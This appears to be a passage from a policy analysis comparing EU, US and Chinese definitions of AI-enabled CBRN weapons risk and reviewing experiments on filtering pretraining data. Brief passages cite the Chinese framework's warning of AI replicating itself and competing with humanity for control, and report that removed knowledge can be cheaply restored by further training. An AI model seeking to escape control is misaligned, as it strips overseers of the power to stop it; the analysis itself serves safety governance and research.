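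Capability uplift does not describe accidents well either, since nobody is trying to complete a harmful task. An attacker benefits mostly from a model's correct answers, but an accident may result from its mistakes. A developer that tests only whether its model can help an attacker could miss that risk. The code lists a tendency to "hallucinate" (make things up) and a lack of reliable performance as possible sources of systemic risk, and both are directly relevant to accidents.

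The rest of the entry covers accidents only in part. The words about barriers apply only to malicious actors. The words about impact could apply to an accident, for example if a model helped a laboratory make a more dangerous organism that later escaped. Advice that only made an escape more likely would fit neither, but it would still come under the entry's opening words, because the chapter's glossary defines "including" as introducing a minimum, not a complete list.

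That definition does not strictly exclude a model that lowers barriers only slightly, since lower barriers and greater impact are only the minimum. In cases of doubt, however, signatories interpret the appendix in light of the probability and severity of harm and the Act's definition of systemic risk. A trivial effect would probably not qualify under that interpretation.

### How the entry changed across the drafts

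The first draft of the code appeared on 14 November 2024 and the second on 19 December, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024). Mondaq's *European AI Office Publishes First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* summarises the first draft as attributing CBRN risk to dual-use science that enables the development, design, acquisition and offensive use of weapons. The second draft and later versions located the source of the danger in what a model enables rather than in a body of knowledge.

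| Version | Harm covered | Lower barriers | Greater impact | Activities covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second draft, December 2024 | Weapons attacks | An example, if significant | Not mentioned | Development, design, acquisition and use of weapons |
| Third draft, early 2025 | Attacks or accidents | Part of the minimum, if significant | Part of the minimum, whether or not significant | Design, development, acquisition and use of weapons |
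| Final code, July 2025 | Attacks or accidents | Part of the minimum, if significant | Part of the minimum, if significant | The same, plus release and distribution; materials as well as weapons |

The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) made the largest changes. Its drafters added accidents and greater impact, explaining only that they had "refined and expanded" the descriptions of the risks. The draft covered accidents but then referred only to "such weapons", although a laboratory accident may not involve a weapon. The final text fixed this mismatch by adding "materials".

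The second "significantly" may matter more to developers. The third draft's minimum included any increase in potential impact, so an expert tool that made an attack marginally worse would have qualified, as would much ordinary scientific software. The final wording applies "significantly" to both halves of the definition but doesn't define it.

The second draft also had a note saying that the CBRN entry was without prejudice to legitimate scientific research and beneficial applications. The drafters removed the note from the entry in the third draft, when they added accidents. They gave no reason, but the note would have fit poorly with that addition, because many accidents of this kind would happen during legitimate research.

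### From the definition to a risk estimate

At a minimum, signatories carry out a full assessment before they place a model on the market. They record the results in a Model Report for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models.

Under Measure 2.1, signatories first identify the risks. For most kinds of risk, they compile a list and work out which entries are systemic, but they must always include CBRN because the measure requires them to identify everything in Appendix 1.4. A company whose customers mostly use its model to write software still has to assess whether the model could enable a CBRN attack or accident, although the chapter allows it to match the level of scrutiny to the risk. The duty is to identify a risk of enabling harm, and it applies whether or not the model contains sensitive information.

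Measure 2.2 requires risk scenarios, which describe how the harm might come about. A useful CBRN scenario would identify who is involved, what they can already do, where they are likely to get stuck and how the model might help. Such a scenario is mainly about uplift, and information matters only if the lack of it is what stops the attacker. Signatories choose an "appropriate" number of scenarios and level of detail. The third draft was stricter, requiring at least one scenario for each risk, with the pathway to harm and its sources. It also called for developers to consider foreseeable misuse "whether negligent, reckless, or wilful". The final measure omits these words, so a developer could more easily write scenarios about terrorists and leave out laboratory negligence, even though negligence causes many accidents.

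Under Measure 3.1, signatories gather "model-independent information". The suggested methods include web searches, literature reviews, records of past incidents, expert interviews and analyses of what other models on the market can do. This step is the most closely related to information access, since searching the web and the literature can show what an attacker could find without the model. The results could serve as a baseline for measuring uplift, though the code's measure does not require that use.

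Measure 3.2 requires signatories to test the model, using evidence from the previous step to design the tests. Their methods must be at least state of the art, and some of the testing must be open-ended so that it can reveal unexpected abilities. The examples include sets of questions and answers, tasks, simulations and "human uplift studies", which compare what people can do with and without a model. Uplift studies measure how much a model's knowledge helps people, while question sets mostly measure the knowledge itself. The examples also include proxy evaluations for classified material, which would be useful where the real test questions are secret, as some in nuclear weapons science presumably are.

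The measure lists uplift studies only as an example, so a developer can follow it without running one, but would then have to show that its other tests were good enough. Appendix 3 requires evaluations to have "external validity", meaning their results must be a fair guide to how the model behaves outside the test. The developer must also try to bring out the model's abilities at least as well as the attackers in its scenarios could. Its testing team needs access to the model version with the fewest safety measures, since refusals can hide what a model can do. The appendix gives 20 business days as enough testing time for most risks and methods. Outside evaluators must normally test the model too.

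Measure 3.3 combines the scenarios and evidence in a risk model that sets out the pathways by which harm might occur. A developer should be able to tell from this model whether a high test score matters. As in AI 800-1, help with one step of an attack may make no difference if the attacker cannot complete another step.

Under Measure 3.4, the developer then estimates the probability and severity of harm. The estimate can be a number or a label such as "moderate" or "critical". For CBRN and the other always-assessed risks, the third draft had asked developers to make best efforts to use quantitative indicators. Dropping this request may have been sensible, since there have been so few CBRN attacks that a precise probability would be mostly guesswork. But the change also makes it harder for the AI Office to compare developers, because one company's "moderate" could be another's "critical".

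Signatories monitor the model after release under Measure 3.5. They might collect reports from users, watch public forums, analyse usage data in ways that protect privacy, or record breaches of the model's rules. These methods can show that someone asked about a dangerous subject, but rarely whether the answer helped, and a group that used a model successfully in secret might leave no sign. Signatories must also give independent evaluators free access to the model, including a version with minimal safety measures, unless the model qualifies as similar to or safer than one already judged safe. The evaluators can look for abilities that the first round of tests missed.

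### Where information still matters

NIST suggests reviewing training data for CBRN information. Measure 3.1 of the EU code also mentions reviewing training data, but its example is checking for signs of "data poisoning or tampering", where someone has corrupted the data to make the model misbehave. The code's third draft listed reviews of training data without stating their purpose. A dataset full of weapons research could pass a review for poisoning if nobody had tampered with it.

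Samwald and colleagues put "filtering and cleaning training data" first on the list of possible safety measures under Measure 5.1. Their example was data that might give a model undesirable tendencies, such as written reasoning that doesn't match how the model reached its answer. The wording is broad enough to include removing papers on dangerous pathogens, but the list is only illustrative, so no signatory has to remove them. A developer might instead filter what users ask and what the model answers, train the model to refuse, or give only vetted users access. The measure does require the chosen protections to suit the risk and hold up when people try to defeat them.

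The code is more direct about information that comes out of the assessment. Under the third draft, signatories were not to share test data with a high risk of proliferation, such as test questions that someone could use to train a harmful model. Under the final code, a developer can normally delay an independent evaluator's publication by at most 30 business days, but can delay it longer in exceptional cases, such as when disclosure would materially increase the risk. Signatories that publish summaries of their Model Reports also leave out details if publishing them would weaken their protections. In these cases the drafters treated information as a hazard because of what someone could do with it.

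In Recital (f), signatories recognise that advancing the state of the art in safety includes finding targeted methods, such as ones that reduce biosecurity risks "without unduly reducing beneficial biomedical capabilities". They also acknowledge that such precision takes more technical effort than cruder methods. A model that refuses every question about viruses may be easy to build, but it would also refuse doctors' legitimate questions.

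Recital (f) affects how a developer responds to the CBRN risk but doesn't change what the risk covers. A developer could have read the note in the second draft as excluding legitimate research from the risk altogether. Under the recital, a developer whose model is very good at virology must still assess what it could enable, even if the model is valuable for vaccine research. But the developer has a reason to prefer a narrow restriction over a broad one if both make the model acceptably safe. The word "unduly" allows some loss of useful capability, and the recital gives no way to decide how much is too much.

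### The missing baseline for "significantly"

"Lowering" and "increasing" imply a comparison, and "significantly" implies a minimum size. The CBRN entry gives neither a baseline nor a minimum, and the glossary does not define "significantly". Suppose a model raises a novice group's chance of success from 1 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000, and an expert group's from 200 in 1,000 to 230 in 1,000. The novices' chance triples, while the experts' rises by 15 per cent. Yet in 1,000 attempts by each group, the model adds 2 successes for the novices and 30 for the experts. If novices made 20 times as many attempts as experts, they would gain 40 extra successes for every 30 the experts gained. The entry does not settle which of these increases is significant.

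Like NIST's definition, the entry does not specify a baseline. The code's rules on similar models do not supply one either, although they compare a new model with an older one.

Under Appendix 2, a developer may treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" compared with a "safe reference model" under certain conditions. The developer must not foresee any materially different risk scenario. The new model's scores on relevant benchmarks must be no higher than the reference model's, within a negligible margin, though the developer may disregard small gains in capability that do not materially increase the risk. There must also be no other known difference that would make the new model materially more dangerous. A model that qualifies does not need outside evaluation before release, and its developer can skip some later reporting.

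These rules determine how much new testing a developer has to do, but they do not define how much help is significant. They also compare two models, whereas a measure of uplift would compare the same person with and without a model. The comparison may therefore show that a successor adds little, even if the older model already helped novices a great deal. Marginal risk in AI 800-1 has the same problem.

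This worry is more than theoretical because of how models qualify as reference models. An older model can qualify if it has gone through the full assessment. It can also qualify if it was on the market before the code's publication in July 2025, provided the developer knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. A model can therefore become a reference point without anyone having tested its CBRN uplift under the code.

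The equivalent rule in the third draft was tighter. It covered only "safely derived models", which developers had made directly from an earlier model, for example by compressing it or training it further. The earlier model also had to have passed the code's own process. The drafters warned that too broad a definition of similar models could open a "big loop-hole". The final version no longer requires a model to be derived directly from the earlier one, but its other conditions still limit that danger, especially the requirements to consider new scenarios and to leave a safety margin for uncertainty.

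Other parts of the code contain comparisons, but none measures marginal risk. Model Reports must compare test scores with human baselines where these apply, which can show that a model beats a typical virologist on an exam but not that it helps a novice. They must also compare the model's risk with safety measures in place to its risk when testers draw out its full abilities, but these are two states of the same model. Commitment 6, on security, comes closest. It does not require a developer to protect a model from theft if its capabilities are inferior to those of at least one model that anyone can download, since a thief would gain little from stealing it. The code does not apply this reasoning to the CBRN entry. Doing so would have a drawback, because one dangerous open model could then make every later model look harmless.

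The code requires each developer to set measurable risk tiers for CBRN based on model capabilities, which means deciding what counts as significant. The developer must also justify its tiers to the AI Office. This gives outsiders more to examine than NIST's reference to an organisation's own risk tolerance, but two developers could still set different thresholds. The chapter also states that adherence to the code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the Act.

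METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, has published an example of the safety framework that signatories must write. METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025) repeats the entry's words about attacks or accidents. It groups CBRN with the other three specified risks because these risks could have cascading effects or an asymmetric impact, or be difficult to contain. A later version, METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), is written from the viewpoint of a hypothetical developer and draws mainly on the code, so it illustrates how a company might apply the entry but does not show how any company has done so.

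A shared reading of "significantly" is more likely to come from the signatories and their regulator. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 companies that signed the whole code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral AI, and adds that xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Signatories have set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help them apply the code consistently. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gave 2 August 2026 as the start of the Commission's enforcement powers, and since that date signatories have had a practical reason to agree on what the word means.

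## The Chinese framework: control over weapons knowledge and capabilities

NIST first defined the risk in terms of information in 2024, then added design capabilities. China's definition developed in almost the opposite direction. In September 2024, the standards body TC260 described the risk in terms of how much ability a person needs to make and use weapons, without mentioning information. In version 2.0, a year later, TC260 put weapons knowledge first and explained how AI models come to contain it and who might get it from them.

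### Version 1.0 and the American executive order

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) places the weapons risk under the heading "misuse of dual-use items and technologies". "Dual-use items" is an export-control term for goods with both civilian and military uses. TC260 warns that improper use or abuse of AI could seriously endanger national security, economic security and public health. One example is AI "greatly reducing the capability requirements for non-experts" to design, synthesise, acquire and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. The other is AI designing cyber weapons.

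This is very close to Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, whose first example of a dangerous model was one "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts". Both texts list the same four activities in the same sequence, followed by a cyber example that mentions automated discovery of vulnerabilities and a wide range of potential targets. The Chinese wording was therefore probably adapted from the order or from something that quoted it.

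TC260 changed some of the American order's wording, replacing "barrier of entry" with "capability requirements". A capability requirement is something a person must be able to do. "Barrier" is broader because it can cover almost anything that stops a person, including a lack of money or a supplier who refuses to sell. A model that only helped a group raise funds would lower a barrier without changing the capability requirements. The Chinese list also has missiles where the American one has radiological weapons.

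Even so, the 2024 wording comes close to describing capability uplift. It covers help that conveys no information, such as software that runs laboratory equipment by itself, where the person in charge would need less skill and might learn nothing. But TC260 did not quantify "greatly" or specify a baseline, so it is unclear whether the non-expert is assumed to already have a search engine or another model. Like the order's example, the wording also leaves out a trained scientist who uses AI to make a more dangerous weapon than anyone could make before, though the general wording about national security might cover that case.

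### What changed in version 2.0

TC260 rewrote the entry for version 2.0. Jiang (2025) translated the central passage in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, an article for the state-run newspaper China Daily. Sheehan and Singer quoted parts of the official English text.

| | Version 1.0 (2024) | Version 2.0 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the risk | Misuse of dual-use items and technologies | Loss of control over weapons knowledge and capabilities |
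| People of concern | Non-experts | Extremists and terrorists |
| Source of the danger | Improper use or abuse of AI | Broad training data and retrieval, without effective governance |
| What AI changes | Non-experts need far less capability | Attackers acquire knowledge, and perhaps the ability to use it |
| Activities | Design, synthesise, acquire and use weapons | Design, manufacture, synthesise and use weapons |
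| Consequence | Serious risks to national security, economic security and public health | Weaker control regimes and greater risks to peace in all regions |

TC260 identified people by their lack of skill in the 2024 entry and by their intentions in the 2025 entry. The example in 1.0 does not cover a chemist with a doctorate who joins a terrorist group, but 2.0 clearly does. A layperson who wants to poison a neighbour for non-political reasons is a non-expert, but probably not an extremist or a terrorist. A government weapons programme fits neither description well. TC260 also dropped the reference to improper use, which might have covered a careless scientist, so 2.0 covers accidents less clearly than the EU code does.

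In version 1.0 the non-expert acquires a weapon, but in the official English translation of version 2.0 extremist groups and terrorists "may be able to acquire relevant knowledge". Jiang's translation uses "know-how" instead of "knowledge", which suggests practical skill as well as facts. Both translate the same Chinese text, so neither word is a strong basis for interpretation, but in both translations attackers first learn something.

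The word "capabilities" is ambiguous too. In the name of the risk, it seems to mean what people can do with weapons knowledge. But in Jiang's translation, the "capabilities" that terrorists could exploit are those of the AI system, which draws on broad training data and can look things up. A developer could therefore read the entry as describing either what its model can do or uplift, which is what users could do with the model's help.

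### From training data to weaker controls

The account in 2.0 starts with the training data for AI models, large and varied collections of text that may include foundational knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Any collection with enough physics, chemistry and microbiology textbooks does contain some of the theory behind all three. Sheehan and Singer thought the passage was perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgment that modern AI training inevitably takes in dual-use knowledge.

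TC260 then turned to retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents while it answers. A model with retrieval can use a paper published after its training ended, or one that its developer deliberately left out of the training data. The developer may not know which documents the model can reach, because a company that builds a product on the model can connect it to the company's own library or to the internet. Neither NIST's definition nor the EU code's CBRN entry mentions retrieval by name.

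According to the framework, without effective governance, extremists or terrorists could exploit these systems to acquire the relevant knowledge and, in Jiang's translation, "even to design, manufacture, synthesize and use" the weapons. This extends the risk from information access to capability, but the framework does not explain how an attacker would get from one to the other. Aum Shinrikyo's lead scientist had written protocols and still could not make them work, so a model that only found him more documents might not have helped.

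TC260 could have filled this gap with material from elsewhere in its framework. According to Jiang, it wrote in the preface to 2.0 that progress in AI had been "beyond expectation" and gave high-performance reasoning models as an example. These models work through a problem in stages before they answer, so they may be better at finding out why a laboratory procedure failed. Such help leads to capability much more directly than a document search does. Yet the framework's explanation of the weapons risk relies on training data and retrieval, both sources of text.

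Finally, TC260 expected this spread of knowledge to undermine existing control regimes and increase the risks to peace and security in every region. It did not specify in this passage which controls it meant. The claim is plausible for controls on knowledge, because secrecy loses some of its value if a model can piece together a restricted result from open sources. It is also plausible for lists of controlled goods, which lose some of their value if a model can suggest alternatives that are not on them. The claim is weak for controls that depend on physical inspection, and a rule that requires a licence to buy certain equipment still applies however much the buyer has read.

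### Two meanings of "loss of control"

The weapons entry in 2.0 concerns loss of control over knowledge about weapons and the ability to use it. Human attackers benefit from this loss, and the AI system may do exactly what its user asks. This differs from the usual meaning of "loss of control" in AI safety, which is that an AI system acts on its own and people can no longer stop it.

The other meaning also appears in 2.0, so the two are easy to confuse. TC260 added a principle on trustworthy applications and preventing loss of control. Jiang quotes the framework's warning that AI might one day make a sudden leap in intelligence, replicate itself and compete with humanity for control. According to Sheehan and Singer, the remedies include human decision-making at critical stages and "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations.

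An off switch can stop a chatbot from helping terrorists only if the operator notices the misuse, and by then the users may already have their answers. Keeping humans in charge of final decisions also does little to prevent this misuse, because the person deciding could be a terrorist.

Chinese policy has since used "loss of control" mostly to mean AI acting on its own. According to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a May 2026 policy lists "operational loss of control" as a risk of AI agents and requires developers to improve how they detect, block and recover from agents' improper behaviour. These rules are mostly not protection against weapons misuse, though someone searching Chinese AI policy for the phrase could easily count them as such.

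### Missiles are included, radiological weapons are not named

A missile delivers a weapon, and its warhead may be conventional. The NIST and EU definitions don't include missiles, although the EU entry covers the release and use of CBRN weapons and so might cover help with delivering one. The Chinese entry covers help with missiles as such. The practice of grouping missiles with CBRN weapons probably comes from export control, as the heading in version 1.0 did. TC260 also wrote in that version that anyone supplying AI models abroad should comply with export control requirements.

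Including missiles considerably widens the range of dual-use knowledge for developers. The science behind missiles overlaps with civilian rocketry and aviation, so a company that wanted to leave out everything relevant to missiles would have to decide whether to leave out a good deal of ordinary aerospace engineering too.

Radiological weapons are missing from the weapons entry in 1.0, the name of the risk in 2.0 and the training-data measure in both versions. Sheehan and Singer use the term CBRN when they discuss 2.0, but the list in 2.0 is nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. A developer could reasonably read "nuclear" to include radioactive sources, but one who followed the list literally could leave them out.

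### Excluding sensitive training data

Sheehan and Singer report that TC260 recommended one countermeasure to the weapons risk in version 2.0 of its framework: developers should exclude sensitive material on high-risk subjects, including nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles, from their training data. TC260 had asked for the same exclusion in almost the same words in 2024, a year before it published an explanation of how training data creates the risk.

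Version 1.0 listed this measure with the others on data, next to rules on personal information and intellectual property. The weapons entry was in the section on real-world risks, where the measures were mainly about use. TC260 wanted providers to limit their services according to users' actual needs and to cut features that people might abuse. It also wanted better tracing of what people end up using AI systems for, to prevent uses such as making weapons of mass destruction.

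A risk described as capability therefore had remedies of both kinds. Removing a feature that operates laboratory equipment would reduce what a user can do, whatever information the model can provide. Tracing is closer to export control, where a seller asks what the buyer intends to do with the goods. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can look for worrying patterns in how people use it, but not once people have downloaded the model and run it on their own computers.

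This is a serious limitation in China, where developers have increasingly promoted open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The original developer can do little to trace how a model is used or withdraw a feature after release. Leaving data out of training is one of the few precautions that remain when someone copies the model, which may be the best argument for TC260's emphasis on data. But anyone who downloads the model can train it further on the missing material or give it tools to look that material up.

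TC260 recognised part of this problem in version 2.0, where it warned that open-source foundation models make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones. Its countermeasure was to strengthen the assessment of how security flaws spread from these models to others. Sheehan and Singer found this unsatisfying, and it is particularly ill-suited to the weapons risk. A model's skill at chemistry is not a flaw, so an assessment of flaws could easily miss it.

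The exclusion also fits awkwardly with TC260's explanation of the risk, because TC260 was worried about foundational knowledge but asked developers to exclude "sensitive" data. If foundational knowledge counts as sensitive, developers would have to remove textbooks that every science student needs; otherwise, the knowledge that worried TC260 stays in the training data. TC260 probably meant for developers to remove specialised material and keep the basic science, but that would address only part of the danger it described.

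The wording is nonetheless stricter than that of its American and European counterparts. NIST suggests reasonable measures to review training data, with removal where appropriate, and the EU code lists filtering as one possible safeguard among several. TC260 wrote that developers should "ensure exclusion". This is only a recommendation, but taken literally it sets a very demanding standard, because no filter catches everything. It also covers only training data. A perfectly filtered model could still find a dangerous document through retrieval, which TC260 had identified as part of the problem. Experiments are needed to determine whether filtering actually makes a model less helpful to attackers.

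China may rely on controlling information partly because this suits the way it already regulates AI. Sheehan and Singer wrote that control over politically sensitive content has been the main driver of China's binding AI rules. Developers who must already control their models' political output have staff and tools for finding unwanted text, and could use them to look for text about weapons too. Testing whether a model helps a novice complete a difficult task takes quite different skills.

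### Testing and the five risk levels

In version 1.0 of the framework, TC260 called for AI systems to be tested and assessed according to their risk. It also wanted developers to register systems whose computing and reasoning capacities had reached "a certain threshold", which it did not specify. In version 2.0, it called for "establishing an AI safety assessment system". Assessments under either version could include uplift studies, but a call for assessment doesn't require them. A regulator could satisfy it by checking whether a model refuses a list of forbidden questions.

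Sheehan and Singer wrote in October 2025 that the science of measuring AI safety was immature everywhere and that China's evaluations of the most serious risks lagged behind those of the United States. So even a clear instruction to test for uplift might have been hard to carry out well at the time. The Standard reported in September 2026 that China's approach relies on obligations on developers, state-backed standards, security assessments and outside testing. None of the four is specific to weapons, and what they contribute to CBRN safety depends on what assessors choose to test.

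The main tool in version 2.0 for deciding how much care a system needs is a new grading scheme that takes into account the system's level of intelligence, what people use it for and how widely they use it. According to SESEC, the scheme has five levels of risk: low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious.

Level of intelligence is the factor most closely related to capability uplift. A more capable model can usually give better help with a difficult scientific problem, so a high intelligence grade should prompt a closer look at CBRN risk. The grade is a rough guide, because a model may be excellent at mathematics but poor at laboratory troubleshooting, or the reverse.

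A system's use matters because a customer service chatbot and a laboratory assistant present different opportunities, even when both run on the same model. Scale is harder to apply because a system with fewer users can pose a greater risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a homework assistant has 50 million users, of whom 1 in 10 million wants to build a weapon. If it raises each of these 5 people's chance of success by 0.1 percentage points, the expected number of extra successes is 0.005. A laboratory assistant built on the same model has only 300 users, but one is an attacker whose chance rises by 10 percentage points. The expected number is then 0.1, or 20 times as high.

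A grade that relied heavily on the number of users would rank these two products in the wrong order. Scale matters when would-be attackers are spread evenly among a product's users, but a determined attacker will look for the most useful product. For a laboratory assistant, the company's checks on who can open an account may matter more than the number of accounts.

The scheme also leaves open who would apply it to weapons. According to Sheehan and Singer, TC260 wants sector regulators to adapt the grades to their own fields. This makes sense for a hospital or a bank, but a general chatbot that can discuss virology belongs to no single sector, and a health regulator may not consider terrorism its responsibility. The EU code avoids this problem by requiring every signatory to assess CBRN risk.

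Ten days after releasing version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal standard on classifying and grading risk. According to SESEC, the standard will cover methods for grading AI applications. If the final version grades applications but not their underlying models, several products built on a model with a dangerous ability could all be graded low-risk. A standard could prevent this by setting a minimum risk grade for each product based on its underlying model.

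### Chinese and foreign readings

Commentators have tended to treat the weapons risk as new in 2.0. Sheehan and Singer listed CBRN misuse among the changes that made 2.0 a significant evolution in the risks covered. They also quoted Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, who considered the discussion of extreme risks one of the most important updates. Hong wrote that 2.0 had brought existential risks into policy considerations, citing the use of AI to develop weapons of mass destruction and AI that evolves uncontrollable behaviour.

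Both of Hong's examples were already in version 1.0, which had the entry on non-experts and another on AI that might try to seize control from humans. Version 2.0 added the causal explanation and gave these dangers more prominence. Hong is right about the prominence, but a developer who read 1.0 carefully would have learned about the weapons risk a year earlier, and in terms closer to uplift.

Geopolitechs went further in treating the risk as one of access to information. Its summary of 1.0 describes the risk as helping malicious actors gain access to knowledge of nuclear or biochemical weapons, although the entry in 1.0 refers to non-experts and capability requirements, not to knowledge. Its summary of 2.0 mentions the spread of such knowledge and omits capabilities. If a specialist in Chinese AI policy condenses both entries this way, busy developers may well do the same and conclude that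 they only need a good filter.

Chinese security scholars have continued to treat knowledge and capability together. *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响* (Lu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) is a collection of essays from Tsinghua University on the misuse of AI by non-state actors. It begins with the claim that advanced AI is profoundly changing how people obtain both technical capabilities and specialist knowledge. Much like 2.0, it focuses on terrorist organisations and international criminal groups. Tsinghua researchers had discussed the subject with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, in Munich that February.

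It is harder to tell how Chinese companies interpret the entry. In 2025, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed twelve developers that had published policies for their most advanced models, none of them Chinese. Such policies usually include the capability thresholds at which a company would add protections, so they would show whether a developer was thinking about uplift or only about removing text. More companies may have published policies since.

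Version 3.0 focuses more on what AI systems do. The state news agency Xinhua's report on the release, *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), mentions an updated risk classification but nothing specific about weapons. The grading principles now have their own appendix, as TC260's table of contents shows, and another appendix covers managing risks from AI agents. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a Korean commentary, lists five-level grading as new in 3.0, but SESEC had already described the five levels in 2.0.

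According to the commentary, the largest structural change is the separate treatment of agents and of physical AI, such as robots. Under the new appendix, each agent should have its own identity and only the permissions it needs, and a human should approve high-risk operations. These rules could matter for CBRN in a way that data exclusion does not, because they apply to an agent that orders supplies or runs equipment, whatever text its model was trained on. They would work best if someone other than the user, such as the supplier or the laboratory, had to give the approval, since an attacker would approve the agent's next step.

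## Limiting information: training data, retrieval and answers

A developer that treats CBRN risk as a matter of information can leave documents out of the training data, restrict what the model can look up, and have it refuse requests or filter its answers. TC260's advice on the weapons risk concerns the training data, as do several of NIST's suggested actions. Since 2025, researchers have published experiments on whether removing documents from the training data reduces a model's knowledge of dangerous subjects.

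### Removing documents before training

A language model learns most of its facts in pretraining, when it processes a collection of at least hundreds of millions of documents. Developers have to inspect a collection this large with software. The simplest method is to search for words on a list. A classifier makes finer distinctions. It is a smaller model that has learned from examples to score how likely each document is to be hazardous. The developer removes every document that scores above a chosen threshold and trains the language model on the rest.

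In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built a filter that can combine a classifier with a list of terms drawn from specialist biology papers. Documents containing fewer than two of the terms, more than 90 per cent of the collection, pass without further review. The classifier then checks the rest. It used less than 1 per cent of the computing power needed for training, so a company with the resources to train a model can also filter its data.

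Deciding where to set the threshold is harder. In an invented example, a collection of 10 million documents contains 20,000 sensitive documents (0.2 per cent) and 500,000 on ordinary biology and chemistry. The detection rate is the share of sensitive documents that the filter removes, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless documents that it removes. In this example, three-quarters of the harmless documents removed are on ordinary biology and chemistry, because those look most like the sensitive ones.

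| | Strict threshold | Lenient threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 95% | 80% |
| False-positive rate | 2% | 0.2% |
| Sensitive documents removed | 19,000 | 16,000 |
| Sensitive documents left | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Harmless documents removed | 199,600 | 19,960 |
| Ordinary biology and chemistry lost | 149,700 (30%) | 14,970 (3%) |

With the strict threshold, the filter wrongly removes only 2 in every 100 harmless documents, but these include 30 per cent of the ordinary biology and chemistry. Harmless documents are so common that even this small error rate removes about ten of them for every sensitive document in the whole collection. The lenient threshold keeps most of the ordinary biology and chemistry but leaves in four times as much sensitive text.

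Real filters make many mistakes of this kind. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) reports that the hazardous-biology filter in O'Brien's study caught 98 per cent of the documents in its target category, but only 44 per cent of the documents it flagged belonged in that category. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) argues that such mistakes are hard to avoid partly because dangerous and harmless science share vocabulary, concepts and causal explanations, so a keyword search cannot separate them.

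The number of sensitive documents left is also a poor guide to what the model will know. If the 1,000 remaining documents repeat most of what was in the 19,000 removed, the model may still learn it. Documents that nobody would call sensitive can also contain useful passages. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, note that GPT-2, an early language model, learned some basic French from short quotations in English documents.

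### Experiments on filtering

O'Brien and colleagues trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They trained one on unfiltered data and the others on filtered data. The strictest filter used only the word list and removed 8.42 per cent of the documents from the main phase of training. They then tested the models on biology that is related to weapons work but fairly harmless in itself. The filtered models did no better than guessing on one version of the test, and their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

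O'Brien and colleagues (ICLR 2026) also tested how well the filtered models resisted relearning the missing subject when trained further on it. The models withstood about 300 million tokens of such text, more than ten times as much as models protected by methods applied after pretraining. This matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can train further. The study is good evidence about how small models answer multiple-choice biology questions, but its models were not competitive with others of their size, and nobody tested whether they would help a person carry out a task.

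*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), from a group at Anthropic, reports a much smaller effect. The group targeted CBRN information in general and compared six ways of detecting it. They trained pairs of models on equal numbers of examples, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. Filtering lowered accuracy on harmful questions from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent. Because guessing would score 25 per cent, they described this as a 33 per cent reduction, which left two-thirds of the model's advantage over guessing. The unfiltered model knew little to begin with, so the result is weak evidence of how filtering would affect a model that scores far higher.

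At the chosen threshold, the model's scores did not drop significantly on any test of harmless abilities. When the researchers filtered more aggressively, the main loss was in chemistry and biology. One of their combined filters slightly increased the model's score on harmful questions, even though its second stage had done best in their classifier tests. They suspected this was because their test documents were AI-written and differed from real training text. A developer that reports only a filter's performance on made-up documents has therefore not shown that the filter works.

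The strongest follow-up on language models is Rathi and Radford's study of January 2026. They filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents, so a useful paper could stay in the training data without its sensitive passages. Their models were too small to show dangerous abilities, so they tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology. Token filtering left the largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, as bad at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one 7,000th of the computing power. Removing whole documents was equivalent to cutting computing power by a factor of only about 30. Both kinds of filtering became more effective as models grew. Token filtering slightly reduced performance in biology but had no visible effect on more distant subjects.

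These figures come from medicine, a large subject with its own vocabulary. Weapons-relevant knowledge is scattered through legitimate papers and may be harder to pick out. The 7,000-fold figure also measures how well a model predicts text, which is different from how much it would help someone.

Filtering also has some effect on the specialised systems that Sandbrink called biological design tools. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, removed viral proteins from the training data of models that learn from protein sequences. They tested models with between 8 million and 3 billion parameters. Larger models normally predict the effects of mutations better. With the filter, they kept 99 per cent of this improvement for non-viral proteins but only 36 per cent for viral ones. One weakness is that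 most of the loss in the models' basic ability to predict viral sequences came from viruses that the researchers had not classed as pathogens of concern.

Further training on the removed data restored nearly all of the lost performance and cost about 80 dollars in computing time for the largest model. Maiwald and colleagues estimated that reversing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would also cost less than 100 dollars for someone who already had suitable text and the necessary skill. O'Brien and colleagues had argued that assembling such text might become the main obstacle. If so, filtering an open-weight model would delay a poorly equipped amateur much more than a trained specialist.

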